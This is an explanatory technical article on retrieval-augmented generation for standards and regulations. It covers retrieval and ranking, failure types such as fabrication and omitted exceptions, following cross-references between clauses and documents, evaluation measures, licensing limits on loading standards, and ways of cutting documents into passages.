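# Retrieval-augmented generation for standards and regulations: context selection, cross-references and reliable answers

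## What does retrieval-augmented generation do, and what counts as a wrong answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A search picks out passages that look relevant from a collection of documents, and the model receives them with the question and writes an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words, and set new records on three question-answering tests. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of AI tools for lawyers, compares the method to an open book. Without retrieval, the model depends on what it retained from training and may give a realistic but false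 number for an obscure rule.

Standards and regulations are an obvious place to try retrieval-augmented generation, because the people who work under them spend a good deal of time looking things up. A standard is a document of technical requirements that a recognised body issues and that a law or contract sometimes makes binding. Both standards and regulations consist of numbered clauses, which many laws call articles. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for engineers who consult the European train-control specifications daily; one of the three documents loaded into it runs to 701 pages. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) is aimed at compliance staff whose questions about Korean research funding can depend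 on a statute, a decree, a ministerial notice and a manual at once. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at nuclear reviewers, who judge whether a reactor's safety report meets the licensing rules. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) concerns drones, where both the authorities and the applicants want help.

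In railways, as Russo and colleagues point out, a misreading could compromise the safety of the system. Elsewhere the risk is legal. New York City released a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check city rules. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), some of its answers would have led businesses to break the law, for instance by taking a cut of employees' tips or refusing cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The city added a warning not to treat the responses as legal advice, so users had to check the answers themselves, even though they had asked because they didn't know the rules. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken the chatbot down.

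### From a question to an answer

Suppose a plant engineer asks how often to test the relief valve on an outdoor air receiver, a tank that holds compressed air. In an invented standard for such equipment, the right answer rests on four clauses:

- clause 7.2 requires a test of every relief valve at intervals of 24 months;
- clause 7.6 halves the intervals in 7.2 for equipment exposed to the weather;
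- clause 3.9 defines which devices count as relief valves;
- clause 4.1 of a second standard, which 7.2 cites, lays down how to carry out the test.

The engineer should therefore test the valve every 12 months.

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages, which are the units that the search returns whole. Many papers call them chunks. Russo and colleagues made passages of about 1,000 characters and let neighbouring ones overlap by 200, so that a sentence near a cut keeps some of its context. In *GEMS-RAG*, Azad, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead split the US manual of road signs and signals by paragraph. They labelled each of their 5,705 passages with its part, chapter and section, and with the manual's own distinction between binding requirements, guidance, options and explanation.

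The software then indexes the passages, usually by both meaning and wording. A separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The system stores these embeddings. When a question arrives, it computes the question's embedding and looks for the passages with the closest ones. To search by wording, systems commonly use BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. *Exploring Structural Complexity in Normative RAG with Graph-based approaches* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and colleagues, 2026), a study of European telecommunications standards, describes the trade-off between the two methods. BM25 works well when the question contains the exact term but poorly when the standard uses a synonym. Embeddings capture the general sense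 but can blur the precise vocabulary on which standards depend.

In the invented example, the keyword search finds clause 7.2 from the words "relief valve". Clause 7.6 ranks low in both kinds of search because it doesn't mention a valve, a receiver or a test, only an interval, a clause number and the weather.

The system merges the two lists of results and often gives the best candidates to a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together and scores how well they fit. The top few passages, say ten, go into the context, which is all the text that the model receives with the question. The context window, the most text that a model can take in at one time, limits how many passages fit. A mistake at any stage carries forward. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built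 a pipeline of this design to collect its errors. One of their questions asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence. The search found both sentences, one of eight years and one of four. The reranker put the eight-year sentence below the cut-off, so the model named the defendant with the four-year sentence.

The model writes the answer last, normally citing clause numbers. Azad and colleagues add a final check that each cited section, figure or table exists in the manual.

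### Five kinds of failure

Wrong answers are often called "hallucinations", but vendors have used the word to mean different things. Magesh and colleagues quote one executive at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters who seemed to reserve it for invented cases and statutes, and another who applied it to any response that sounds plausible but is completely false. In its broad and more useful sense, a hallucination is a statement that an answer presents as fact but the sources do not support. For standards, it is useful to distinguish between types of failure more finely, because they need different checks.

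The crudest is fabrication, in which the model supplies a specific answer that does not exist in the documents. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a Westlaw research tool that attributed a statement about deadlines to a paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules. There is no such paragraph. An existence check like the one in *GEMS-RAG* would catch that, though it would miss an invented number with a real clause attached. Fabrication also tends to fill gaps left by the search: the railway testers saw more hallucinations when they asked what an acronym stood for and the retrieved passages were poor. (Those engineers were using small models, of seven billion parameters or fewer, that could run on the company's own machines.)

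A claim can also go beyond its sources when all the information it draws on is in them. Leung and colleagues asked a model which of two companies had cut its liabilities more. According to the documents, one company's reduction was $30 million, but the model added two figures from the context and reported $50 million. A reader who looks up those two figures will find both, and has to redo the reasoning to see that their total is meaningless.

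An answer can also make a true claim but cite the wrong clause for it. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer "misgrounded" and count it as a hallucination, on the reasonable view that the citation is itself an assertion. They consider these errors potentially more dangerous than outright invention, because the link works, the source is genuine, and only someone who reads the source will notice that it does not support the claim. Ju and Lee rank a false citation as worse than a missing one, which in their view only leaves the answer incomplete.

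That ranking is hard to accept when the missing clause holds a condition or an exception. An answer that leaves out clause 7.6 is incomplete, and an engineer who follows it will wait twice as long as the standard permits. Ju and Lee themselves insist that a system must find every exception that could apply, because people who ask about regulations often leave out details of their situation. *Think Inside the Chunk* offers little reassurance on this point.

 

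*Think Inside the Chunk* (2026) examined test scenarios that language models had written from UN Regulation No. 152, on emergency braking systems in vehicles. The required braking result depends on whether the vehicle is laden, and the models frequently confused the laden and unladen conditions. The scenarios' wording was close to perfect, and even those with wrong numbers often scored near the maximum of 1.0 on a standard measure of textual similarity to the correct version. A check on wording alone would therefore have missed these errors.

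Human scoring can also miss omissions. Magesh and colleagues label an answer correct if everything in it is accurate, even when it does not fully address the question. That rule is defensible for legal research, where the lawyer will read on, but their count of hallucinations therefore excludes some answers that a compliance officer would call wrong.

The remaining failure is answering when the system should abstain, which means declining to answer because the context does not support an answer. Leung and colleagues asked a model how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The context covered 2018 but contained nothing about fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised no funds that month. In a compliance setting, the same mistake would be to report that no requirement applies when the search had only failed to find one. Abstaining can also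 be wrong, as in the first railway trial, where the system sometimes returned its stock refusal to questions it should have answered.

### Faithful to the passages, and still wrong

Suppose the search returns ten passages for the engineer's question, including clauses 7.2 and 3.9 and the test method from the second standard, but not clause 7.6. The model answers that the engineer must test the valve every 24 months and describes the method. The interval is wrong, even though the context supports every statement in the answer.

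An answer is faithful if the context supports its claims. A faithful answer may still be incorrect, and a response that contains the expected answer may also make unsupported claims. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering in companies, therefore scores faithfulness and correctness separately. Jeon and colleagues also scored both, on 200 questions about a reactor's safety report. Their system reached 0.93 out of 1 for faithfulness and 81.5% for accuracy, and the two scoring methods agreed only 66.2% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from the language models that did the judging, but it is too large for one score to substitute for the other.

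Magesh and colleagues supply a real case with the same shape as the invented one. Asked about abortion law, the tool Lexis+ AI relied on a court decision that was genuine and that no later court had overturned. That decision described the test from an older case, *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool reproduced the description and gave the wrong test. (Their own term "grounded" needs care here. They require support from the law that actually governs, whereas computer scientists usually ask only whether the answer matches the documents supplied, which is what faithfulness means.)

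A better model for writing the answer would not necessarily help the engineer. Clause 7.6 contains a cross-reference, a statement that sends the reader to another clause, in this case 7.2, but 7.2 does not refer back to 7.6. If the model receives only 7.2, nothing in its input indicates that an exception exists, so it has no particular reason to abstain. Azad and colleagues point out that a passage in an engineering standard can be relevant to the question but insufficient without its related provisions, so a system can retrieve the right fragments and still produce a noncompliant answer. The drone paper cites evaluations of working systems in which many incomplete or incorrect answers came from missing or inadequate retrieval rather than from mistakes in the writing.

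### Measuring the search and the answer

To separate a bad search from a bad answer, researchers score each against a list of the clauses that the question needs. For the search the basic measure is recall at *k*, the share of the needed passages found among the first *k* results. If *N* is the set of needed passages and *R* the set of the first *k* results, then

recall at *k* = |*N* ∩ *R*| / |*N*|.

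Ju and Lee add a stricter measure called full coverage, which is the share of questions for which the search retrieved every needed passage. For a single question, it is either yes or no.

Citation precision and citation recall apply the same idea to the finished answer. Citation precision is the share of the cited clauses that are correct for that answer. Citation recall is the share of the needed clauses that the answer cites. Suppose the engineer's answer cites five clauses: the three needed ones that the search found, one on valves for steam boilers, and one on air hoses. The last two are distractors, passages that resemble the needed evidence but don't answer the question. If each passage holds one clause, the scores are as follows.

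| Measure | Count in the invented example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 10 | 3 of 4 needed clauses among the ten passages | 75% |
| Full coverage at 10 | 1 needed clause missing | Fails |
| Citation precision | 3 of 5 cited clauses correct | 60% |
| Citation recall | 3 of 4 needed clauses cited | 75% |
| Faithfulness | Context supports every claim | 100% |

Recall of 75% makes the system look better than it is. If a search had a 75% chance of finding each needed clause, independently of the others, it would find all four for only about 32% of questions that need four clauses (0.75 to the fourth power). Recall is also the same whichever clause is missed, though missing the definition in 3.9 would probably have done the engineer no harm.

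All of these scores except faithfulness depend on the list of needed clauses, which is difficult to draw up. When Ju and Lee audited theirs, they corrected errors in how clauses had been attributed in 38% of the items. They also score mainly by whole article, so an answer that cites the right article but the wrong paragraph gets full credit, even if the paragraph it missed contains the exception.

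Other papers use the same names for different measures. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) follows a benchmark called ALCE, in which citation recall is the share of sentences in the answer that their cited passages support, and citation precision is the share of citations that help to support a sentence. Neither measure uses a list of needed clauses, so the engineer's answer could score 100% for citation recall with the exception missing, as long as the cited passages support every sentence it does contain. The scoring is also automatic and imperfect. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), it matched human judgement 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision. The mismatches arose partly because the checking model could not detect partial support.

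## Why are references between standards hard to follow?

In the relief-valve example, the exception that the search missed was a few clauses below the rule it changed. Often the missing text is in another document, and the only sign of it is a phrase such as "in accordance with" followed by a number. Drafters write this way because, if ten standards need the same test, describing it once and citing it ten times is safer than keeping ten copies in agreement. But this leaves many clauses incomplete on their own, and a system that cuts documents into passages and retrieves them one at a time separates these clauses from the text they depend on.

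### Kinds of reference

An internal reference points to another place in the same document, and an external reference points to a different document. Even internal references can be hard to follow because many are relative. For example, "Paragraph 1" means the first paragraph of the current article, so software that separates a passage from its article heading removes the information needed to interpret the phrase.

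References also differ in whether they are binding. The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (2021) set the drafting rules for the two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under these rules, a normative reference makes some or all of the cited document's content a requirement of the citing document, while an informative reference only gives background. Each standard lists its normative references near the front and other sources in a bibliography, but the normative list only names documents. To find out which requirement a document supports, the reader has to find the sentence that cites it and check whether the wording is "shall be tested in accordance with" or "further guidance is available in". Annexes can also be normative or informative, and a normative annex is as binding as the main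 text, even though it is at the back among material that a reader may skip.

References to definitions are the easiest to overlook because they often have no number. If clause 3.9 defines "relief valve", that definition applies wherever the term appears. A standard can also import the whole vocabulary of another standard in one sentence. Nair and Anish (2026) note in *From Regulation to Requirements* that some regulations also define the same term more than once, for different contexts.

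Laws add two kinds of reference that can leave a question unanswered even when a search finds the right page. One is delegation, where a provision leaves the substance to a lower rule. Jalocha and Michelsen (2026), in *CRAwLeR*, give an example from the Polish law on the fire service. Article 124z directs the interior minister to determine by regulation, among other things, which body examines firefighters who return from rescue work abroad. Someone who asks which body that is will find the article but not the answer, which belongs in the minister's regulation. The researchers used a language model to write test questions, and five of the 28 Polish questions they sampled asked for a fact that the law only tells a minister to settle.

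The other kind of reference applies a provision by analogy. Section 93 of a Danish law on commercial foundations requires an interim balance sheet if the parties sign a merger statement more than six months after the end of the last reported financial year. Section 101, on mergers between a foundation and a wholly owned subsidiary, provides only that section 93 "applies correspondingly". The reader has to work out which parts of section 93 carry over and what to substitute in them. Section 101 doesn't describe the balance sheet, and section 93 doesn't mention the subsidiary, so neither is a close match for a question about both.

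### An exemption in another standard's annex

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example now asks which noise test the outdoor air receiver must pass before it enters service. In two invented standards, A and B, four pieces of text bear on the question:

- clause 8.3 of Standard A requires every receiver to pass the noise test in Standard B before it enters service;
- clause 5 of Standard B describes the test and sets the limit;
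- clause 1 of Standard B mentions that Annex C restricts the application of some clauses;
- paragraph C.2 of that annex, which is normative, provides that "Clause 5 does not apply to installations in the open air".

The right answer is that the receiver needs no noise test. A model given only clause 8.3 will answer that the receiver must pass the test in Standard B, which is faithful to the clause but wrong. If the search also finds clause 5, the answer will still be wrong but more convincing, because it can include microphone distances and a limit in decibels. In this case, the mistake leads the company to run a needless test. If the annex had instead set a stricter limit for outdoor equipment, missing it could have put a noncompliant machine into service.

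A search by meaning may well miss paragraph C.2. An embedding will probably place "in the open air" close to "outdoor", but the paragraph has little else in common with the question. It doesn't mention a receiver, noise or a test, and the embedding model can't infer from the words "Clause 5" what that clause contains. A collection of plant standards will also have plenty of passages on noise and on corrosion, lightning and drainage for outdoor equipment, and many of them will rank above C.2. A keyword search does no better, because the paragraph doesn't contain the word "outdoor".

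Following the references would lead to the exemption indirectly. A hop is one step along a cross-reference, from a clause to the clause it cites. The hop from clause 8.3 leads to Standard B as a whole. The obvious next place to look is clause 5, which contains the test but doesn't mention the annex. The route to C.2 goes through clause 1. The Directives require drafters to mention every annex somewhere in the text, so some route will exist, but it may not start from the clause that the annex modifies.

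A system therefore has to detect that clause 8.3 contains a reference, resolve the reference to the right clauses of Standard B, and judge that C.2, unlike most of Standard B, answers the question.

### Detecting a reference

Detection is the most mechanical of these steps, and software already does it fairly well. Nair and Anish built a tool called Reg2Req, which uses GPT-5 to read a regulation clause by clause and derive software requirements from it. As a by-product, it lists the references in each clause. They ran it on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, and the EU AI Act.

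| | GDPR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| References extracted | 197 | 306 |
| Correct | 196 | 306 |
| Missed | 36 | 44 |
| Precision | 99.5% | 100% |
| Recall | 84.5% | 87.4% |

The tool was almost always right when it reported a reference, but it missed between one in eight and one in six references. Most of those it missed were in unusual sentence structures. In Article 14(3) of the GDPR, it missed "paragraphs 1 and 2", a plain internal reference without an article number. This omission matters because Article 14(3) sets the deadline for giving people certain information about the use of their data, and paragraphs 1 and 2 list that information.

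Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) obtained a similar result with a different method in *ComplianceNLP*. Their system compares new financial rules with a bank's internal policies, using a map of 12,847 provisions and the links between them. They found the cross-references by combining fixed text patterns with a trained classifier. An expert checked 500 of the links and judged 94.7% of them correct. Two experts also listed every reference in 150 provisions by hand, and the map contained an estimated 87.3% of them.

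Both systems are therefore better at avoiding false references than at finding all the real ones, though the opposite would be better for compliance work. A later stage can discard an irrelevant passage brought in by a false reference, but when a real reference is missed, the clause looks complete and nothing shows that a passage is missing.

In the relief-valve example, software that detected every reference in clause 7.2 would still have missed the exception, because the exception refers to the clause and the clause doesn't refer back. To get from the rule to the exception, software has to extract the references from the entire collection beforehand and record them in both directions.

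### Resolving it to the right clause

Once software has detected "paragraphs 1 and 2" in Article 14(3), finding them is easy. Other references are hard even for specialists. Guo and colleagues had three compliance experts annotate regulatory sentences and measured the experts' agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The experts reached 0.89 on whether a sentence expresses an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or a recommendation, and 0.86 on identifying the entities it names. Agreement was lowest, at 0.78, on resolving cross-references. Most of the disagreement came from implicit references, which rely on another provision without citing it. A score of 0.78 is still respectable, but it means that the answer key for this step is uncertain, so a system's measured errors will include some cases on which experts would differ.

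Similarity of meaning is a poor guide for resolving references. A reference to Article 25(2) picks out one paragraph by its number, but embeddings give similar values to paragraphs on similar subjects, which are likely to include Article 25(1). Early versions of ComplianceNLP that resolved references with embeddings alone scored 72.3 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall. Adding the recorded links between provisions raised the score to 89.1, and Guo and colleagues call this their most important design decision. The program that checked the system's answers disagreed with the human experts on 16 of 200 outputs, and in about ten of those cases the cause was confusion between provisions as similar as Articles 25(1) and 25(2).

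The layout of the source documents also matters. Cross-reference scores were highest, at 89.7, for filings and rules from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which come in a standardised format. They fell to 85.3 for the EU's rules on investment services and to 81.2 for Basel III, the international accord on bank capital. A reference in Basel III can lead from one revision of the accord to a later one and then to an article of an EU regulation. Engineering standards contain similar chains of references. References that span several documents accounted for 28 of the 100 extraction errors that Guo and colleagues examined by hand.

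### Judging whether it matters

Following every reference would soon fill the context with irrelevant text, so a retrieval system has to choose which ones to follow. Reg2Req sorts references into three types. A definition reference brings in the meaning of a term, an exception reference limits the clause or makes it conditional, and a neutral reference does neither. GPT-5 correctly classified 92.9% of the references it extracted from the GDPR and 95.4% of those it extracted from the AI Act.

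The labelling is accurate, but it cannot show whether a reference matters. For example, clause 8.3 of Standard A cites Standard B for a test method. The wording makes this reference neutral, but following it leads to the exemption that decides the engineer's question. Nair and Anish based the labels only on the wording of the citing clause because finer distinctions would need legal interpretation. A system could reasonably use the labels to follow exceptions and definitions first, but it could not safely ignore the neutral references.

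Their derived requirements also show what happens when a tool repeats a reference without following it. From Article 28(3) of the GDPR, the tool produced the requirement that the system "shall respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4". A human rater gave this 1 out of 5 for correctness. It is true to the source, but a programmer can't act on it. Under paragraphs 2 and 4, a company that processes data for someone else needs the client's written authorisation to bring in a subcontractor, and must impose the same data-protection duties on the subcontractor. For both laws, the derived requirements scored lowest on correctness, at 3.74 out of 5 for the GDPR and 3.54 for the AI Act. The low marks came mainly from clauses with exceptions or conditions and from clauses that grant rights.

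Guo and colleagues measured how answer quality changes as references accumulate. They used a checking program to estimate grounding accuracy, the share of outputs that the source provisions support.

| References in the obligation | Grounding accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| One | 93.4% |
| Two | 89.8% |
| Three or more | 84.6% |

The error rate thus rises about fivefold, from 2.9% to 15.4%. Accuracy was even lower, at roughly 79%, for nested conditions spread over several articles, but that estimate rests on only 38 cases. References may not be the only cause, since an obligation with three of them is probably also longer and more complicated in other ways. The bank that tried out the system still treats the number of references as a warning sign and requires an analyst to review every serious finding whose source obligation has three or more.

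### Searching for a clause that only makes sense with another

Most retrieval tests don't show whether a system used a reference or just found a passage with the right words. Jalocha and Michelsen designed CRAwLeR to separate the two. Each question has one target passage containing a cross-reference, and the passage clearly matches the question only to a reader who knows what the reference points to. One question from the Polish set asks when public art schools receive their subsidy for textbooks. The target passage states that the grant "referred to in paragraph 1" is payable between 6 May and 15 October, but only paragraph 1 mentions schools or textbooks.

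The researchers took seven long laws in Danish and seven in Polish and picked out the passages that refer to other passages of the same law. A language model wrote a question for each, given both the passage and the text it cites. The researchers then applied an adversarial filter, discarding every question for which BM25 or an embedding search ranked the target among its first ten results, since an ordinary search could find it without the reference. A language model checked the remaining questions. After both steps, 300 of 4,299 Polish candidates and 158 of 3,111 Danish ones remained.

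To give the search a fair chance, Jalocha and Michelsen had another model read each law in full and write a short note on every passage. They added each note to its passage before indexing. Each question has a single target, so recall at 10 is the share of questions for which the target appeared in the first ten results.

| | Danish, keywords | Danish, embeddings | Polish, keywords | Polish, embeddings |
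|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 1 | 5.1% | 16.5% | 6.7% | 19.3% |
| Recall at 5 | 26.6% | 44.3% | 37.7% | 49.0% |
| Recall at 10 | 39.2% | 55.1% | 47.0% | 58.7% |

Without the notes, recall at 10 would be zero by construction, so the notes clearly help. But the figures don't show the success rate on everyday questions, because the filter removed many of those for being too easy. Some of the questions are also faulty. Of the 28 the researchers checked by hand in each language, 22 Polish and 24 Danish questions worked as intended.

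The notes explaining each passage limited the search. Using a smaller model to write them cut recall at 10 on the Polish set from 58.7% to 41.7%, while using a weaker embedding model made almost no difference. Some notes only paraphrased the passage. Another, on a Danish rule about places in homes for the elderly, described the topic correctly but left out the words "except per § 55", and the question was about that exception.

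Even when the search found the target, the passages that the target cites often ranked above it. In the embedding search, at least one cited passage outranked the target for 17 of the 22 sound Polish questions and 16 of the 24 sound Danish ones. A system that passes on only the top few results could easily include the explanation of the grant but leave out the dates.

CRAwLeR covers only one-hop references within a single document. Jalocha and Michelsen tried longer chains, but the models that wrote the questions did not use them reliably, and the extra passages added noise. More than 80% of the questions depend on a single cited passage. The target is always the passage that contains the reference, not the one it points to. The engineer's noise question is harder because it crosses into another document, takes more than one hop, and has its answer at the end of the chain. If search with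 good notes finds the target for fewer than 60% of the simpler questions, there is little reason to expect it to find Annex C unaided.

### When the referenced document changes

A dated reference names a particular edition of a document, and an undated one does not. Slides from JISC/JSA (2026), two Japanese standards organisations, quote a dated reference from the 2026 rules for standards committees: "ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2:2021, 3.1.1". The year is necessary because a later edition could use the subclause number 3.1.1 for something else. Part 2 therefore requires a date for any reference to a specific clause, table or figure. It allows undated references only to complete documents, and only where the committee can accept any changes in future editions. An undated reference applies to the latest edition, including any amendments.

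Dated and undated references both cause problems for software. A dated reference is exact, but it may point to an edition that the publisher has since replaced and that a company may no longer keep. An undated reference stays current but can't name a clause, so the system has to find the right one.

Clause 8.3 of Standard A cites Standard B without a date. If a new edition of Standard B deletes paragraph C.2, the outdoor receiver will need a noise test even though Standard A has not changed. A system that indexes only the old edition of Standard B will still give the old answer and support it with an accurate quotation. If the index holds both editions, their passages will be nearly identical, and a search has no basis for ranking the one in force first. The index therefore needs to record which edition each passage comes from and when that edition applied. DeepSpecs, a question-answering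 system for mobile-network standards, also records the changes between versions.

Which edition of a standard applies depends on where the reference appears. Using the newest edition is a sound rule for undated references between standards. But when a US federal regulation incorporates a standard by reference, it incorporates only the edition that the government approved. Later revisions have no effect until the agency amends its rule. An engineer may therefore have to comply with one edition under the regulation and a newer one under a contract.

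Updating takes work even when the sources are free. ComplianceNLP checks its regulatory feeds every night, and a new provision takes a median of 18 hours to enter its map. Purchased standards also raise a licensing problem, because under ISO's *Terms and conditions of sale* a single-user licence covers only the edition bought. When a new edition appears, an undated reference points to a text that the buyer doesn't have. Network licences are subscriptions and include editions published during the subscription period.

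### When the referenced document cannot be loaded

A company may have paid for both standards and still lack permission to put them into a retrieval system. Under ISO's terms, buyers may read a standard and apply it in their own operations, but they need a separate licence to use it for any purpose related to artificial intelligence, including "embedding, prompting, querying". This covers almost every step of retrieval-augmented generation, as well as an employee pasting one clause into a chatbot. The terms also require an additional licence for building a standard into databases, compliance systems or AI-enabled tools, even for internal use. ISO opts out of the EU copyright exception for text and data mining, which would otherwise permit some automated analysis.

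A chain of references can run through several publishers, and an AI project may need permission from each of them. IEC's *Terms & conditions* forbid the use of publications from its web store for "the development or operation of a machine learning or AI system". IICRC (2026), a body that writes standards for cleaning and restoration, prohibits any use of AI on its standards and suspends the access of people who break the rule. The Open Group, a technology consortium, requires written permission in its *Copyrights* notice before anyone uses its publications with generative AI. Resellers pass such restrictions on to their customers, and PECB mentions "vectorization, embedding" by name. These prohibitions aren't necessarily final, since ISO, PECB and The Open Group all provide for separate permission.

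The restrictions are most awkward when the law makes a standard binding, because people then have to pay to read what they must obey. US courts have moved towards open access. ASTM, a large American standards body, and two other publishers sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that posts legally binding standards online for free. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use and did not infringe copyright. ASTM then sued UpCodes, which sells services built around building codes. The disputed standards had become law indirectly, because states and cities had adopted a model building code that cites them. In October 2024 a federal court in Pennsylvania declined to order UpCodes to take them down while the case continued, because it thought the company's fair-use defence was likely to succeed. ASTM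 appealed. Members of Congress have proposed the Pro Codes Act, which would preserve copyright in standards cited in law as long as the publisher lets the public read them online for free.

The EU Court of Justice relied on different legal grounds in case C-588/21 P. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish organisation, Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding EU law. The Commission refused to release the four standards. In March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal, holding that such standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified their disclosure. Later that year, ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the EU's General Court over public access to harmonised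 standards.

None of this gives a company a clear right to load the standards. The Washington ruling was about free publication by a non-profit organisation, and fair use is a defence against a claim of copyright infringement but may not protect a buyer accused of breaking the terms of a licence. The European judgment rests on the public's right to obtain documents from EU institutions, and the Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright. The judgment also covered only the harmonised standards, not the standards they cite, so those may still be behind a paywall.

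Licensing probably affects the research as well. Jalocha and Michelsen chose their laws partly because the texts are in the public domain, and Nair and Anish worked on EU legislation that anyone can download. Their results apply to purchased standards only as far as the documents are alike. Statutes have similar numbering and exceptions, but they have no equivalent of an undated reference to a document that must be bought. If the plant engineer's company can't load Standard B, its system can still detect the reference in clause 8.3 and name Standard B in the answer as a document that someone has to check.

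## How should documents be divided, searched and ranked?

A company with permission to load its standards still has to decide where to cut them into passages, how to search the passages and how to rank what the search finds. In the relief-valve example, these settings determine whether clause 7.6 ever reaches the model. (How many passages to pass on is a separate choice.)

### Where to cut

The simplest software cuts after a fixed number of characters or tokens, which are words or pieces of words, regardless of the content. Suppose the standard for air receivers also has a clause on hoses, and the cuts fall like this:

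| Passage | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 The operator shall inspect every hose at the interval in Table 4. |
| 2 | Hoses in sealed storage are exempt. Table 4: Inspection intervals in months. |
| 3 | Below 10 bar: 12. 10 bar and above: 6. 9.2 The operator shall drain the filter daily. |

Real passages are longer, but their boundaries are just as arbitrary. A search about hose inspections will probably find passage 1, which contains the requirement without its exemption. The search may miss passage 3, which contains the intervals but doesn't mention hoses or months. The filter rule at the end makes that passage's embedding even less specific. Even if the model receives passage 3, the text doesn't show whether "12" means weeks, months or years. *RegGuard* (2026), on a compliance assistant for the drug industry, describes both faults of fixed-length cutting, which breaks clauses apart and merges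 unrelated text.

Overlap between neighbouring passages repairs some of these cuts. Singh (2026), in *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried several passage lengths and overlaps on four Indian laws and rulebooks. With passages of 256 tokens and no overlap, the first five results contained about 87% of the needed evidence. An overlap of 32 tokens raised this share to about 90%, but 64 tokens did worse than 32. A 32-token overlap would put the hose requirement and its exemption in the same passage, but not the last rows of a long table and their heading.

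The alternative is to split documents where clauses begin and end. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), on long legal documents, argues for uniform lengths instead, because splitting by section takes work and sections refer to each other anyway. Cross-references are a weak reason to prefer uniform lengths, since a fixed-length passage doesn't contain the cited section either and may contain only part of its own section.

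*StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) reports the largest gain. It compared the two approaches on India's code of criminal procedure, using the same 501 questions and search software for both. The StrucChunk method keeps each section whole unless it is very long. It returned a correct section in the first five results for 80.4% of questions, compared with 55.7% for the other approach. The two approaches produced almost the same number of passages, 491 and 503, so longer passages don't explain the difference.

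The boundaries may not explain all of StrucChunk's result either. StrucChunk also starts each passage with a label giving the law, chapter and section number, and ends it with short extracts from the sections the passage cites. Some of the questions name a section by number, so the search can match them on the label alone. The scoring also uses section labels, which suits passages made from whole sections.

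Passage length did matter in the test on contracts, where most of StrucChunk's apparent gain came from retrieving more text. Its first eight passages contained 48.2% of the needed text, compared with 23.6% for the first eight from the best conventional method. But judging by the precision scores, the eight StrucChunk passages held about as much text as the first 32 conventional ones, which contained 43.6% of the needed text.

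Section-aware passages had much less room to improve results in Singh's comparison of the four Indian texts, which used 800 questions. With the same embedding model and text extraction, they raised recall at 10 from 93.7% to 94.9%. For keyword search they made no real difference (91.2% and 91.0%). Singh counted a passage as correct if it contained the evidence for the answer, usually a single paragraph or table row, even if the passage had been separated from its exemption. Every method of dividing the texts preserved about 98% or more of that evidence.

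None of these scores measures whether a requirement was retrieved with its exception. Keeping the two together is the best reason to split documents at clause boundaries, but such splitting doesn't help when the exception is in a different clause, as with 7.6. The system then has to use the document's wider structure, as Al Masoud and colleagues tried to do with telecommunications standards.

### Keywords or meaning

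The BM25 formula shows why keyword search does well with exact terms and clause numbers. The score of a passage *D* for a question *Q* is

BM25(*Q*, *D*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f*(*t*, *D*) × (*k*₁ + 1) / [*f*(*t*, *D*) + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × |*D*| / *L*)]

The sum runs over the words *t* in the question. *f*(*t*, *D*) is the number of times *t* occurs in the passage, |*D*| is the passage's length, *L* is the average passage length, and *k*₁ and *b* are settings. IDF(*t*), the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few passages contain. When *k*₁ is 1.2, a common value, and the passage is of average length, ten occurrences of a word add less than twice as much to the score as one occurrence. A clause number that appears once in the right passage and almost nowhere else can therefore outweigh a common word such as "valve", however often other passages repeat that word.

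This only works if the software keeps the number intact. Many systems strip punctuation before indexing, which can split "7.2" into "7" and "2". In *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts*, Rayo, de la Rosa and Garrido (2025) made an exception for the special characters that legal documents need.

Search by meaning suits paraphrased questions. If an engineer asks how often to check the "safety valve", the question shares only one useful word with clause 7.2, but an embedding model can still place it close to the clause.

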